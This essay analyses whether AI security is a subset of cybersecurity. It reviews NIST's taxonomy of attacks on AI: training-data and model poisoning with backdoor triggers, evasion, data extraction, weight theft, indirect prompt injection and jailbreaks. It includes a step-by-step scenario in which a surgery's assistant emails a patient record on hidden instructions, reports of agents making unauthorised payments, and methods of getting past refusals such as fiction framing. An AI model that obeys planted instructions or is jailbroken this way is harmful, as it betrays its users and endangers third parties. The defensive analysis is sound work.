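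NIST's taxonomy is therefore narrower than AI security. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that securing AI systems will require both defences against adversarial machine learning and ordinary good practice in secure software. Vassilev's slide presentation *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy* (2025) divides the risks slightly differently. It distinguishes "adversarial" risk, which comes from the deliberate acts of motivated adversaries, from "inherent" risk, which includes both hallucinations and security flaws in the platform. Grouping these two is odd, since a security flaw does its damage when somebody exploits it, but other standards cover both subjects.

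The table below covers the main families of attack. It includes the theft of weights, most of which NIST's taxonomy leaves to ordinary cybersecurity.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | What happens | Property lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Part of the training data | The model learns something the attacker chose | Integrity or availability |
| Model poisoning | The model's parameters, or updates to them | The operator runs a tampered model | Integrity or availability |
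| Supply-chain compromise | Data, models or software from an outside supplier | The developer builds the tampered part into the system | Any of the three |
| Evasion | The input to a finished model | The model gives a wrong output | Integrity |
| Membership inference | Questions put to the model | The attacker learns whether a record was in the training data | Confidentiality |
| Training-data extraction | Questions put to the model | The model reproduces parts of its training data | Confidentiality |
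| Model extraction | Questions put to the model | The attacker works out the model's parameters or design, or builds a close substitute | Confidentiality |
| Theft of weights | A computer, an account or a person with access to the weights | The attacker copies the model | Confidentiality |
| Indirect prompt injection | A document, web page or other material that the model reads | The model follows the attacker's instructions | Any of the three |

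### Poisoned training data

Some attackers poison data to make a model useless. In a 2008 experiment that Vassilev and colleagues describe, researchers fed a spam filter junk emails full of words that also appear in ordinary mail. The filter learned to treat those words as signs of spam and blocked more legitimate messages. This is a loss of availability, and the owner will probably notice it because the filter becomes less accurate for everybody.

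*Targeted* poisoning is harder to detect because it changes the model's answers in only a few cases. *Backdoor* poisoning makes the model misbehave only when the input contains a particular *trigger*. For example, an attacker might train the surgery's assistant to recommend one company's drug whenever a question includes an unusual phrase. The supplier could run thousands of tests and miss the backdoor because none of them included the phrase.

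Developers of large models collect text from all over the web, and no single organisation controls all of it. A published dataset may be only a list of web addresses. If the owner of a site on the list lets the domain name lapse, an attacker may be able to buy the domain and replace the content before a developer downloads it.

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of a model's training data to poison it. Larger models would then be safer, because developers train them on more text and the same percentage soon becomes too much for an attacker to write. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

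Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document began with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then several hundred random tokens (the words or word fragments that a model processes). The aim was to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. They measured success by *perplexity*, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

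With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 it worked at every size, and perplexity rose by more than 200. The poisoned share of the training data is easy to work out. A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, and the largest model trained on 260 billion:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

That is about one token in 620,000. For the smallest model, which was normally trained on 12 billion tokens, the same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens. The share differed by a factor of more than 20, yet the attack worked about equally well.

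The result removes a reason to think that size protects a model, at least up to 13 billion parameters. It doesn't show that 250 web pages could corrupt a leading commercial model, which may be much larger and goes through further training before release. Gibberish is also fairly harmless, but Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an existing model (trained it further on a smaller set of examples) so that a trigger made it comply with harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the training data. In another experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German.

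Later work gives mixed evidence about whether backdoors survive further training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that backdoors planted in the initial training survived a full course of clean later training in models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The poison made up 0.1% of the data, roughly 600 times the share in the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained. The backdoor would have been easy to miss after the initial training, when the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, against 58.3% for the clean one. The trigger also had little effect at that stage, because the models had not yet learned the chat format it was designed for. A second way of writing the poisoned documents produced a much weaker backdoor.

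*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a case in which clean training did remove the backdoor. Tampering with 90 of the 4,500 examples of refusals (2%) in the fine-tuning data was enough to make the attack work more than 90% of the time. A further round of training on clean examples of preferred and rejected answers then deactivated the backdoor. The two findings are compatible because the backdoors entered at different stages and the models received different training afterwards. Neither developers nor attackers can therefore be sure whether a backdoor will survive later training.

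Most of this evidence comes from laboratories. The real cases that Vassilev and colleagues list involve systems that kept learning after release. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than a day. Spammers sent millions of emails to Gmail to mislead its filter, and someone submitted altered ransomware samples to the VirusTotal service so that it would misclassify that malware family. None of these attackers needed inside access, because the systems took in whatever the public sent them.

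### Poisoned models and other supplies

An attacker with access to a model can alter it directly, without tampering with its training data. This is called *model poisoning*. It can happen in federated learning, in which several organisations train a model together without pooling their records. Ten hospitals might each train a copy on their own patients' records and send the resulting changes to a central server, which combines them. An attacker who compromised one hospital could send changes that plant a backdoor in the shared model.

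Model poisoning can also happen further up the supply chain. Many companies start from a model that someone else trained, and an attacker can publish a tampered one for them to download. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors persisted after the new owner fine-tuned the model, and even after additional safety training.

A downloaded model can do harm in two ways. Vassilev warns that several common model file formats allow hidden code to run when somebody opens the file. This is an ordinary software attack, and security tools can scan for it. The second way is through a backdoor in the model's weights. Vassilev calls it "meaningless to scan" weights, because the weights alone give no information about what the model will do.

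NIST's scope limit therefore places the hidden code under traditional cybersecurity and the backdoored weights under adversarial machine learning, even though the same attacker may have put both in the same file. The surgery would want its supplier to check for both.

The cryptographic hashes that ETSI requires developers to publish offer only partial protection. They don't help if the publisher is the attacker or unknowingly trained the model on poisoned data. Testing the model can also miss an attack. Companies often compress a model by storing its weights with less precision so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Vassilev and colleagues cite an attack in which the full model seems harmless but the compressed version misbehaves, so a company that tests the full version and installs the compressed one won't detect the problem.

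### Evasion

In an evasion attack the model is finished and the attacker changes only its input. The altered input is called an *adversarial example*. Researchers usually study a version in which the change has to be small. If *f* is the model, *x* the original input and *y* its correct label, the attacker looks for a change *δ* such that

*f*(*x* + *δ*) ≠ *y*, subject to ‖*δ*‖ₚ ≤ *ε*

The first part means that the model mislabels the altered input. In a targeted attack, the model must give a particular wrong label, *t*, so the condition becomes *f*(*x* + *δ*) = *t*. The second part limits the size of the change to *ε*, and *p* specifies how to measure size. With *p* = ∞, no pixel may change by more than *ε*. With *p* = 2, the limit applies to the straight-line distance between the two images, and with *p* = 0 it applies to the number of pixels that change.

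A toy example shows why a small change may be enough. Suppose a crude program for checking moles takes 10,000 pixel values, each from 0 to 255, adds half of them and subtracts the other half, and reports a suspicious mole if the total is above zero. A patient with a harmless mole that scores −15,000 wants to support a false insurance claim. If the patient can change every pixel by 2, which nobody would see, the total can rise by 20,000 and the program will report a suspicious mole. Real image models are far more complicated, and the reasons for their weakness are less certain. One explanation that Vassilev and colleagues mention is that models rely on image features that do not match what people perceive.

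The formula does not include intention. Dirt on the camera lens might produce the same *δ* and the same wrong answer, but NIST would count it as an attack only if somebody had chosen that *δ*.

Attackers can also evade models in the physical world. Researchers have put black and white stickers on road signs to deceive a sign classifier, and have printed spectacle frames that made a face recognition system mistake the wearer for somebody else. Criminals tend to use simpler methods. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector could not confidently classify. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, with no sign of the mathematical optimisation common in research papers. The identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts in the second half of 2020 to fool its face recognition with masks, deepfakes or pictures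 of somebody else. US prosecutors said that one man later used wigs to get fake driving licences past the service, as part of a $2.5 million benefits fraud.

A wig changes a picture by more than any small *ε* allows. The formula defines a problem that researchers can measure and sometimes solve, but it doesn't cover every attack of this kind. Randomized smoothing can guarantee that no change below a certain size will alter a model's answer, though usually only for some inputs and with some loss of accuracy. The guarantee doesn't cover a fraudster who changes most of the picture. Defences without a guarantee have a poor record even against small changes, and one team of researchers got past 13 of them.

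### Secrets in the training data

A model can leak information about its training data even if nobody gets hold of the data itself. In *membership inference*, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether the developer trained the model on it. If the developer used only records of patients with a rare disease, an attacker who learns that someone's record was in the training data also learns that the person has the disease.

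The simplest method works because models tend to do better on examples they have seen. *Loss* measures how wrong a model is. One common version is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct answer. If a model gives a patient's true diagnosis a probability of 99%, the loss is about 0.01, and if it gives 70%, the loss is about 0.36. The attacker sets a threshold, often the average loss on the training examples, and guesses that any record below it was in the training data. The guess can be wrong because some patients are easy to diagnose even if the model has never seen them. More elaborate methods correct for this by training other models with and without similar records.

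In *training-data extraction*, the attacker gets a generative model to repeat text it has memorised. Researchers have recovered email addresses, phone numbers and pieces of newspaper articles this way. Vassilev and colleagues report that attackers generally extract more if they already know more, and that larger models are more likely to reproduce text exactly. The results are not always reliable, since a model may attach a real email address to the wrong person.

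Developers can limit both attacks with *differential privacy*, a mathematical guarantee that any one person's record has a limited effect on the finished model. Stronger guarantees usually make the model less accurate. Differential privacy protects the people in the data but does not stop anyone from copying the model.

### Copying and stealing a model

A company that sells access to a model usually keeps its weights secret. In *model extraction*, a customer sends the model many questions and uses the answers to work out its design or parameters, or to build a substitute that performs about as well. Vassilev and colleagues cite theoretical results showing that exact extraction is impossible and that even finding a functionally equivalent model generally requires a prohibitive amount of computation. But researchers have partially extracted commercial language models, recovering one layer of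 their weights, up to certain symmetries, by questioning them through the same service that customers use.

Extraction is often a step toward another attack. A black-box attacker who has learned the model's design can use stronger gray-box or white-box methods, for example to find adversarial examples.

Stealing the file that holds the weights is more direct. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, describes the weights as the product of large investments in data, algorithms and computing power, and warns that a thief could abuse them almost without restraint. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can refuse requests, watch for suspicious customers and close their accounts, but these measures don't restrain someone who runs a stolen copy.

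Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* summarizes a report co-written by the security company's chief executive. The report identifies 38 distinct ways of attacking the weights. The researchers estimated which ones different attackers could carry out, from opportunistic criminals after money to states with large resources. They then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, and recommended a preliminary set of protections for each. A company can use the levels to decide which attackers it wants to keep out before buying protections.

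Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have since extended the scheme with *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the first version of a standard for the highest level, published in May 2026. A system at SL5 "could plausibly thwart" top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber institutions, which may have expertise years ahead of anything publicly known. The title uses "AI security" for the protection of data centres, much of which would fall under traditional cybersecurity in NIST's taxonomy.

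RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) applied the same approach to the methods and know-how that companies use to improve their models. It sorts 44 ways of attacking this know-how into nine categories and proposes five levels of protection. Know-how is harder to guard than weights because it is not contained in one file. An engineer can give some of it away in a short conversation or by leaving it on a screen that a visitor can see.

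Model extraction, which relies on carefully chosen queries, and the theft of weights through a break-in both take the same kind of secret from the model's owner. If AI security means protecting AI systems and their models against deliberate attack, it should cover weight theft as well as extraction. NIST separates them because the methods are different and security specialists already have taxonomies for break-ins.

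### Indirect prompt injection

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, with no reliable way to keep them apart. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party attacks by placing instructions in that material, and the user is often the victim.

The risk grows when the model is an agent with tools at its disposal. Suppose that the surgery has given its assistant access to incoming letters, patient records and email. An attack might unfold as follows:

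1. The attacker sends the surgery a letter that looks like an ordinary referral, but includes text that a human reader is unlikely to notice.
2. A doctor asks the assistant to summarise the day's post.
3. The software adds the letter to the model's prompt, along with the doctor's request and the supplier's standing instructions.
4. The model treats the attacker's text as another instruction, and asks the email tool to send a patient's record to an outside address.
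5. The tool sends it, because the assistant has permission to send email.

The attacker never logs in to anything and doesn't need to know which model the surgery uses. The leaked record is a loss of confidentiality. Other instructions could make the assistant leave a warning out of its summary, which breaks integrity, or keep it busy with a pointless task, which reduces availability. The surgery can limit the damage by giving the assistant only the permissions it needs, or by having a doctor approve any email that contains patient data. No complete fix exists, and Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that this is not a technical problem that one solves and moves on from.

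*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people try this attack outside the laboratory. The study searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive of the public web for nearly 4,000 telltale phrases, such as orders to ignore previous instructions, and added results from two search engines for internet-connected machines. After removing tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, it confirmed 15,387 cases on 11,722 pages. In the web archive, about one page in 125,000 contained an injection. About 70% of the injections were in parts of a page's code that a browser does not display. The search relied on known wording, so it would have missed injections phrased in new ways.

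Khodayari and colleagues found about 4,000 injections meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, 3,000 meant to expose automated visitors, and 1,500 meant to improve somebody's reputation. The most common template instructed the model to return random numbers. Many of the people responsible weren't trying to steal anything, but they fit the definition of an attacker because they deliberately interfere with other people's AI systems. Some of them probably think of themselves as defenders.

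Khodayari and colleagues then ran 5,200 trials with 13 models, asking them to summarise web pages that contained injections. Smaller models followed the injected instructions up to 8% of the time when they received the page as plain text. When the page kept its structure, such as its headings and tags, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. These rates are modest, but summarising is a low-stakes task. A 1% failure rate would be more serious for an agent that reads thousands of pages a day and can spend money.

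Google searched several editions of the same archive and published its results in April 2026. It used pattern matching, then used its Gemini model to classify the intent of each passage, and then had people check the results. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Most were crude, and Google saw little use of the advanced techniques researchers had published in 2025. It found a few attempts to steal data and some commands to delete a user's files, but these looked mostly like experiments and pranks. The archive leaves out most social media, so neither search covers everything an agent might read.

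By the summer, criminals had made money from the technique. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes two active campaigns documented by the security company Zscaler. Attackers hid instructions in malicious websites, and AI agents that visited the sites followed the instructions and made payments their users had not authorised. The database summary is AI-generated, so it is weaker evidence than a count of web pages that people have checked. But it reports financial losses, whereas the two searches mostly found text placed where a model might read it.

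## Is AI security really a subset of cybersecurity?

People can agree with the UK government and ETSI that AI security is a subset of cybersecurity and still mean different things. On the *aim reading*, AI security belongs to cybersecurity because both aim to protect systems from adversaries. On the *controls reading*, it belongs there because the measures security teams already use are enough to protect AI systems too. A surgery manager who accepts either reading will make the security team responsible for the prescribing assistant, but one who accepts the controls reading will also assume that the team already knows how to protect it.

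The claim that AI security is a subset of cybersecurity is easier to defend if it is about aims. An AI system consists of computers, software and data, which are what cybersecurity protects. Putting a sticker on a road sign so that a car's camera misreads it is an attack on integrity, because it deliberately makes a system process information wrongly. It is a less obvious case because the attacker never touches a computer, but cybersecurity has long covered attacks that need no break-in, such as flooding a website with requests until it stops working.

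The controls reading depends on how well existing measures work on AI, and here the evidence is mixed.

### AI as software

In their 2023 report for ENISA, Bezombes and colleagues argued that AI is essentially software, so measures that protect software can also protect AI. Their example was data poisoning, which general standards on software quality do not mention but do cover as a form of data manipulation. A company that already controls who may edit its data therefore has some protection against poisoning. On this view, security teams mostly need guidance on how to apply the standards they have.

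Bezombes and colleagues also acknowledge limits to their argument. Quality checks are harder when nobody can see why a model gives a particular answer. Machine-learning models also accept a larger range of inputs than rule-based programs, so testers cannot try every input. A dose field that takes whole numbers from 1 to 100 has 100 possible inputs. A 200-word letter drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10⁸⁰⁰ possible versions, although most of them are nonsense. Ordinary software can accept letters too, but it usually stores or displays the text without acting on its meaning.

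In 2023, some of the relevant research, including work on evasion and poisoning, was also too immature to support full standards. Bezombes and colleagues concluded that adapting existing standards would help but might not cover everything.

### NIST's control overlays

NIST has taken the same approach in more detail. Its catalogue SP 800-53 lists security and privacy *controls*, which are measures such as limiting access or keeping logs. An *overlay* adapts the catalogue to a particular technology or setting. NIST is writing a series of voluntary overlays for AI because, according to the slides for its *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (2026), the controls for AI systems "will largely be similar" to those for any other software.

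NIST (2026) worked through eleven controls as examples in an outline of the overlay for predictive AI. It kept the wording of all eleven and added guidance to each. For vulnerability scanning, it also specified when to scan, for instance after a significant change to the model.

One of the eleven is *least privilege*, which means giving each user only the access their work requires. NIST's guidance applies this to machines as well as people. The program that trains a model, the service that runs it and the software that monitors it would each have a separate identity, with access only to the data and files it needs. The table shows how this and four other controls from the outline apply to the surgery's assistant. The assistant is a generative system, which makes it a harder case than the ones NIST had in mind.

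| Control | How it helps the surgery | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Access enforcement | Only authorised staff can use the assistant or open its files | An authorised doctor can still give it a hostile letter |
| Least privilege | The assistant cannot send email unless its work requires it | An attacker can still exploit the permissions it does need |
| Event logging | Investigators can see which letter the assistant read before it sent a record | The log may not show why the model obeyed the letter |
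| Impact analysis | The supplier checks how a new setting affects the model's answers | The checks may miss a backdoor with a rare trigger |
| Prevention of exfiltration | The supplier tests whether questions can draw out training data | An attacker may find questions that the supplier did not try |

The catalogue is not confined to old-fashioned measures, and already has an entry for differential privacy.

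The outline is good evidence that much of cybersecurity carries over to AI, but that evidence is limited. NIST chose the eleven controls as illustrations and asked reviewers whether the catalogue needed new ones. It also assumed that an organisation had already adopted a standard set of controls for systems of moderate importance. Only five of the eleven are in that set, so an organisation with an ordinary security programme would still have to add the other six.

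The series is also late. NIST first hoped to publish a draft early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025, and the January outline moved the target to the end of June 2026. In May, NIST manager Victoria Pillitteri expected the agency's wider cybersecurity profile for AI "sometime this summer", along with guidance on overlays, according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026). But NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, listed nothing newer than the January outline when NIST updated it on 20 October.

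NIST also plans overlays for generative AI, for single agents, for groups of agents and for AI developers. These will be a harder test of the controls reading than predictive AI is. NIST is already more cautious about agents in its workshop slides, which describe some threats to them as shared with traditional software and others as arising from combining a model's outputs with software tools. In January 2026 the agency asked the public about possible gaps in existing cybersecurity approaches to agents.

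### Database queries and prompts

SQL injection is one of the best-known attacks on ordinary software. Suppose a receptionist's screen has a box for a patient's surname. The software inserts whatever she types into a command written in SQL, a language for querying databases:

`SELECT * FROM patients WHERE surname = 'Smith'`

An attacker types `Smith' OR '1'='1` into the same box. The quotation mark after "Smith" ends the name early, so the database reads the rest as part of the command. Since 1 always equals 1, every patient meets the condition, and the database returns all the records.

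Programmers prevent this with a *parameterised query*. They send the database a command with a gap in it, and send the typed text separately as a value for the gap. The text can't change the command, so the database looks for a patient whose surname is literally `Smith' OR '1'='1` and finds nobody. This works against any text an attacker could type in the box, including ones no programmer has thought of.

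A prompt has no such gap, because a language model receives the doctor's request and the stranger's letter as one sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that the comparison with SQL injection is dangerous because it leads security professionals to expect a similar fix. Developers can put markers around the letter, train the model to give priority to the supplier's instructions, or scan for suspicious phrases. These measures make an attack less likely to work, but the model has to interpret the markers too, and an attacker can reword an order in endless ways. David C thinks prompt injection will quite likely never have a complete fix.

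NIST's outline recommends checking inputs for system commands, much as security tools look for SQL injection. This seems to be the opposite of David C's advice, but the two positions are compatible because NIST was writing about predictive AI. Both documents use job applications as an example. In David C's, an applicant hides a line in a CV that tells a language model to approve it, and the model may follow the instruction. In NIST's, a predictive model estimates how well a candidate would do. That model would just score the hidden line as more text, although the applicant could still try to raise the score with well-chosen keywords.

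David C suggests treating prompt injection as a *confused deputy* problem, an established idea in cybersecurity. The deputy is a program with more authority than the attacker, who tricks it into using that authority for them. Developers can normally fix a confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable", so developers should limit what a tricked model can do. One simple rule is that a model processing a person's text should have no more privileges than that person. A stranger is not allowed to email patient records, so the assistant should not be able to either while it reads a stranger's letter. Ordinary code has to enforce the rule, because an attacker might trick the model into breaking it. David C also recommends logging failed attempts to use tools, since attackers usually need several tries. A surgery that cannot accept the remaining risk should perhaps not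 use a language model for the job.

This is strong evidence against the controls reading, because no existing control removes the vulnerability. Yet limited privileges and logging are standard security measures. Security teams also cannot stop every employee from believing a convincing email, so they have long limited what each person can do and required a second approval for large payments. An AI assistant differs from an employee partly in scale, because it can read thousands of messages a day and the same trick may work on every copy of it.

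### Patching code and retraining models

Suppose the surgery's booking page shows other people's appointments to anyone who changes a number in the web address. The developer finds the place where the software should have checked the visitor's identity, adds the check and sends out an update, which removes the flaw at every surgery that installs it.

Suppose a poisoned assistant recommends one company's drug whenever a question includes an unusual phrase. The developer can't trace this to a line of code, because the behaviour comes from the combined effect of a vast number of weights. Vassilev and colleagues warn that organisations may be unable to audit a model's weights as they often can open-source software. The developer can train the model further on good examples, but this may change other answers, and the experiments on backdoors found that it removes only some of them. Retraining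 from scratch without the poisoned documents is more reliable if the developer can identify them, but it costs far more than adding a line of code.

A filter that blocks the unusual phrase would be quick to install and would protect patients from that trigger if the developer had identified it correctly. But the backdoor would remain in the model, and the attacker may have planted other triggers.

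The contrast applies to models more than to whole AI systems, since many weaknesses lie in the ordinary software around a model. According to NIST's workshop slides, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation found vulnerabilities in the products of three leading American AI companies, and the companies fixed all of them. OpenAI credited the center with finding a chain of weaknesses that could compromise ChatGPT's agent mode. A developer can stop an attack that depends on several steps by blocking one of them, which may not require changing the model.

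### The limits of proof

Cryptographers can argue mathematically that an attacker without the key cannot forge a message authentication code, although these arguments rest on assumptions. Machine learning has fewer results of this kind. Vassilev and colleagues report that many tasks have no theoretically secure machine-learning algorithm, which makes designing defences "inherently ad hoc and fallible". New defences often seem powerful when published but soon fail against attacks their designers did not foresee.

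Some theoretical results suggest that full protection may be impossible without extra assumptions. One result, cited by Vassilev and colleagues, is that if a model has any probability of behaving in an unwanted way, there is a prompt that will trigger that behaviour. Suppose further training cuts the chance of a dangerous dose from one in a hundred to one in a million. The surgery's doctors might never see such a dose again, but an attacker could still look for the prompt that produces it. The result doesn't establish how hard that prompt would be to find, so training and testing are still worthwhile if they make the search too difficult for most attackers.

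The computer scientist Florian Tramèr has shown that detecting adversarial examples is equivalent to classifying them robustly, so a developer who builds a separate detector to prevent evasion still faces the original problem.

Researchers are also developing training methods with *information-theoretic* guarantees against poisoning, which hold no matter how much computing power the attacker has. Vassilev and colleagues call the results encouraging, but add that the methods need to work on more complex models and under more general assumptions about the data.

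Most ordinary software has no security proof either. Engineers in avionics and cryptography use formal verification, which proves mathematically that a system meets its specification, but in 2025 Vassilev and colleagues described it as so expensive that developers mainly used it where regulations required it. It is therefore fairer to compare AI models with the best-protected parts of ordinary software than with all of it. Even those parts differ from AI models in how exactly their requirements can be stated. Alice can require that nobody without the key be able to produce a valid code, but it is much harder to write an equally exact specification of a good answer to a doctor's question.

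Optimising a model to resist attack may also make it less accurate and less fair, as Vassilev and colleagues note. Training the surgery's AI assistant to withstand attacks might make its ordinary advice less reliable, whereas encrypting patient records does not change their contents.

### Subset or intersection?

An alternative is to place AI security at the intersection of cybersecurity and machine learning. Vassilev and colleagues come close to this by calling for measures from both fields, but they leave open whether AI security involves anything outside adversarial machine learning and cybersecurity.

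Taken literally, the intersection view does not contradict the subset claim. If *S* is AI security, *C* is cybersecurity and *M* is machine learning, then

*S* = *C* ∩ *M* implies *S* ⊆ *C*

because whatever lies in both fields also lies in cybersecurity. The intersection view is more useful as a description of the skills involved, but then "intersection" is the wrong word, since AI security also needs methods that belong to only one of the fields. A guard against password theft, which could let a thief copy a model's weights, needs no knowledge of machine learning. A researcher who trains a model to resist altered images may know little about networks. Few people have both kinds of training, according to what the cybersecurity community told NIST.

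AI security is a subset of cybersecurity in its aims, at least for the deliberate attacks in NIST's taxonomy that break confidentiality, integrity or availability. Existing cybersecurity controls are necessary for AI security but not sufficient. They may provide most of the protection that a predictive model with a narrow task needs, but they cannot reliably separate instructions from data in a prompt or guarantee that a model has no backdoor.

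A defender of the controls reading might reply that cybersecurity will come to include whatever new methods AI needs, as it did with parameterised queries. That is plausible, but the defender can then no longer claim that existing controls are enough. They would be defining cybersecurity as whatever protects computer systems from adversaries, which is the aim reading.

NIST plans to update its guidelines for responding to cybersecurity incidents. Its notice *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2 November 2026) lists the update as future work and announces a report on a workshop with more than 400 participants. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* quotes the report's warning that response cycles designed for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when organisations apply them to AI. For example, after an ordinary attack, the surgery might wipe the affected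 computer and restore its software from a backup. But if an attacker had created a backdoor in the assistant by poisoning its training data before the surgery bought the assistant, every backup would contain that backdoor.

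## Is a jailbreak a security failure or a safety failure?

A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to produce output its developer tried to prevent. Suppose a locum doctor at the surgery asks the prescribing assistant how to poison a relative without a pathologist noticing. The assistant refuses, as its supplier trained it to do. She then asks for a scene from a crime novel in which a character explains the method in detail, and the assistant writes it.

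No record has left the surgery, nobody has altered any data, and the assistant still works for everyone else, so it is hard to say whether the locum has broken confidentiality, integrity or availability. But she has deliberately bypassed a safeguard, and security teams exist largely to stop people doing that.

### The user as attacker

The locum has an account and permission to use it. She broke the supplier's rule, and the person in danger is a relative who may never have heard of the supplier.

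In an indirect prompt injection, such as a stranger's letter that tricks the assistant into leaking a patient's record, the doctor using the assistant is one of the victims and wants the attack stopped as much as the supplier does. A jailbreak serves the user, who has no reason to report it and can try again whenever it fails. Retrying can work because models often answer the same prompt differently each time. If the crime-novel prompt has a 1% chance of working on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

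An authorised user can still cause an ordinary security incident. Intigriti, a company that runs bug bounty programmes, gives the example in *Rethinking CVSS scoring systems amidst AI safety and security* of a customer service chatbot that can look up orders. If a prompt makes the chatbot return another customer's order, confidentiality is lost, and a security team can grade the weakness with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard measure of technical severity. Intigriti argues that harmful or biased answers don't fit CVSS because they harm people, a brand or a company's standing with regulators. The locum's case is similarly difficult because the information she obtained wasn't confidential.

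### How a user gets past a refusal

A model gains most of its abilities in initial training, and developers usually teach it to refuse certain requests afterwards. Vassilev and colleagues describe two weaknesses that people exploit by hand.

One is *competing objectives*. Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse some of them, and a jailbreak puts these two aims in conflict. The locum did this by asking for fiction. Other users tell the model to begin its answer by agreeing, which makes it more likely to comply.

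The other is *mismatched generalisation*, which means that a model can understand kinds of input that its refusals don't cover. A model may have learned to read Morse code or a rare language from the web, but seen few examples of refusing requests written in it. It can then understand such a request without recognising that it should refuse.

Attackers can also automate the search for jailbreaks. In one method, an attacking model writes prompts, the target model answers, and a third model scores how harmful each answer is. These scores can be used as rewards to train the attacking model to write better prompts. Another method searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply with almost any request it is attached to. Some of these strings also work on other models, so an attacker can develop one on a model with public weights and try it on a commercial service.

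### From "abuse" to "misuse" at NIST

NIST's classification of attacks has included a category for this kind of problem since its 2023 edition, published in January 2024. In that edition, Vassilev and colleagues listed "abuse violations" alongside violations of availability, integrity and privacy. They put the category in their chapter on indirect prompt injection, where the attacker is a third party.

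The March 2025 edition instead uses the term "misuse enablement" for circumventing an owner's restrictions, and lists it as a goal of attacks on generative AI in general. The chapter on indirect prompt injection now lists only the three traditional goals, and the index links misuse to prompts that the user writes. NIST's fourth category has thus moved from indirect prompt injection, as in the stranger's letter, towards prompts written by the user, as in the locum's question.

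The 2025 edition also added an author from the US AI Safety Institute and one from the UK AI Security Institute. These additions may have influenced the new category. The 2025 summary describes attacks on the "security, privacy, and safety" of AI systems, while the earlier summary mentioned only security and privacy challenges.

Vassilev and colleagues give a practical reason for including misuse. Developers restrict different things, but attackers often use the same techniques to get around those restrictions. NIST can therefore classify the techniques without deciding which uses are harmful. For example, an attacker might use the crime-novel prompt to get instructions for a poisoning, or to get a crude poem from a model that restricts vulgar language.

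Shared techniques are a good reason for the same researchers to study all jailbreaks. They are a weaker reason for calling every jailbreak a security failure, because the same technique can cause different kinds of harm, or none.

NIST's definition of integrity is a stronger argument. For generative AI, an attacker violates integrity by forcing a system to "misperform against its intended objectives" and produce output that suits the attacker. The supplier intended the assistant to refuse, and the locum made it answer. By that definition a jailbreak is an integrity violation, and NIST would not need a fourth category. But Vassilev and colleagues say integrity violations are dangerous because users trust a system's output, and the locum was not misled, since she got the answer she wanted.

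### Removing safeguards by fine-tuning

Some developers offer fine-tuning as a service, and others publish their models' weights. In either case, a user may be able to train the model until it stops refusing, without needing cleverly worded prompts. Vassilev and colleagues call this *fine-tuning circumvention*.

Removing a model's refusals requires the same access as model poisoning, because both attacks change the model itself. But a poisoner tampers with a model that someone else will trust, while a person who removes refusals usually knows what the altered model will do. Removing refusals and jailbreaking both aim to get output that the developer tried to prevent, so NIST puts them both under misuse.

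A developer that runs a fine-tuning service can still check customers' training examples, test the altered model or close an account, but one that has published the weights can do none of this for copies on other people's computers. Most of the defences that Vassilev and colleagues list for models in use, such as ending harmful conversations, banning users and limiting the number of questions, also depend on the developer running the model.

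That leaves measures taken before release, such as removing dangerous material from the training data or trying to make the finished model "unlearn" it. Removing the material from the data may make the model worse at recognising harmful content, and researchers have recovered knowledge that a model had supposedly unlearned.

Public weights also raise a problem for NIST's definition, which refers to restrictions set by the system's *owner*. Suppose the surgery downloads a model, runs it on its own server and removes the refusals about overdoses because its doctors have to treat them. The surgery now owns the system and has removed the developer's restriction, not one of its own, so calling this an attack would mean that the surgery had attacked itself. Even if the developer's licence forbids the change, violating the licence doesn't involve breaking into a system.

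Treating refusals in a model with public weights as a security barrier is therefore misleading, because the developer has given everyone the means to remove them. A more realistic assessment would start from what the model can do once they are removed.

### What companies pay for

Many companies run *bug bounty* programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting weaknesses. The rules have to specify which reports qualify, so they show where each company draws a line in practice.

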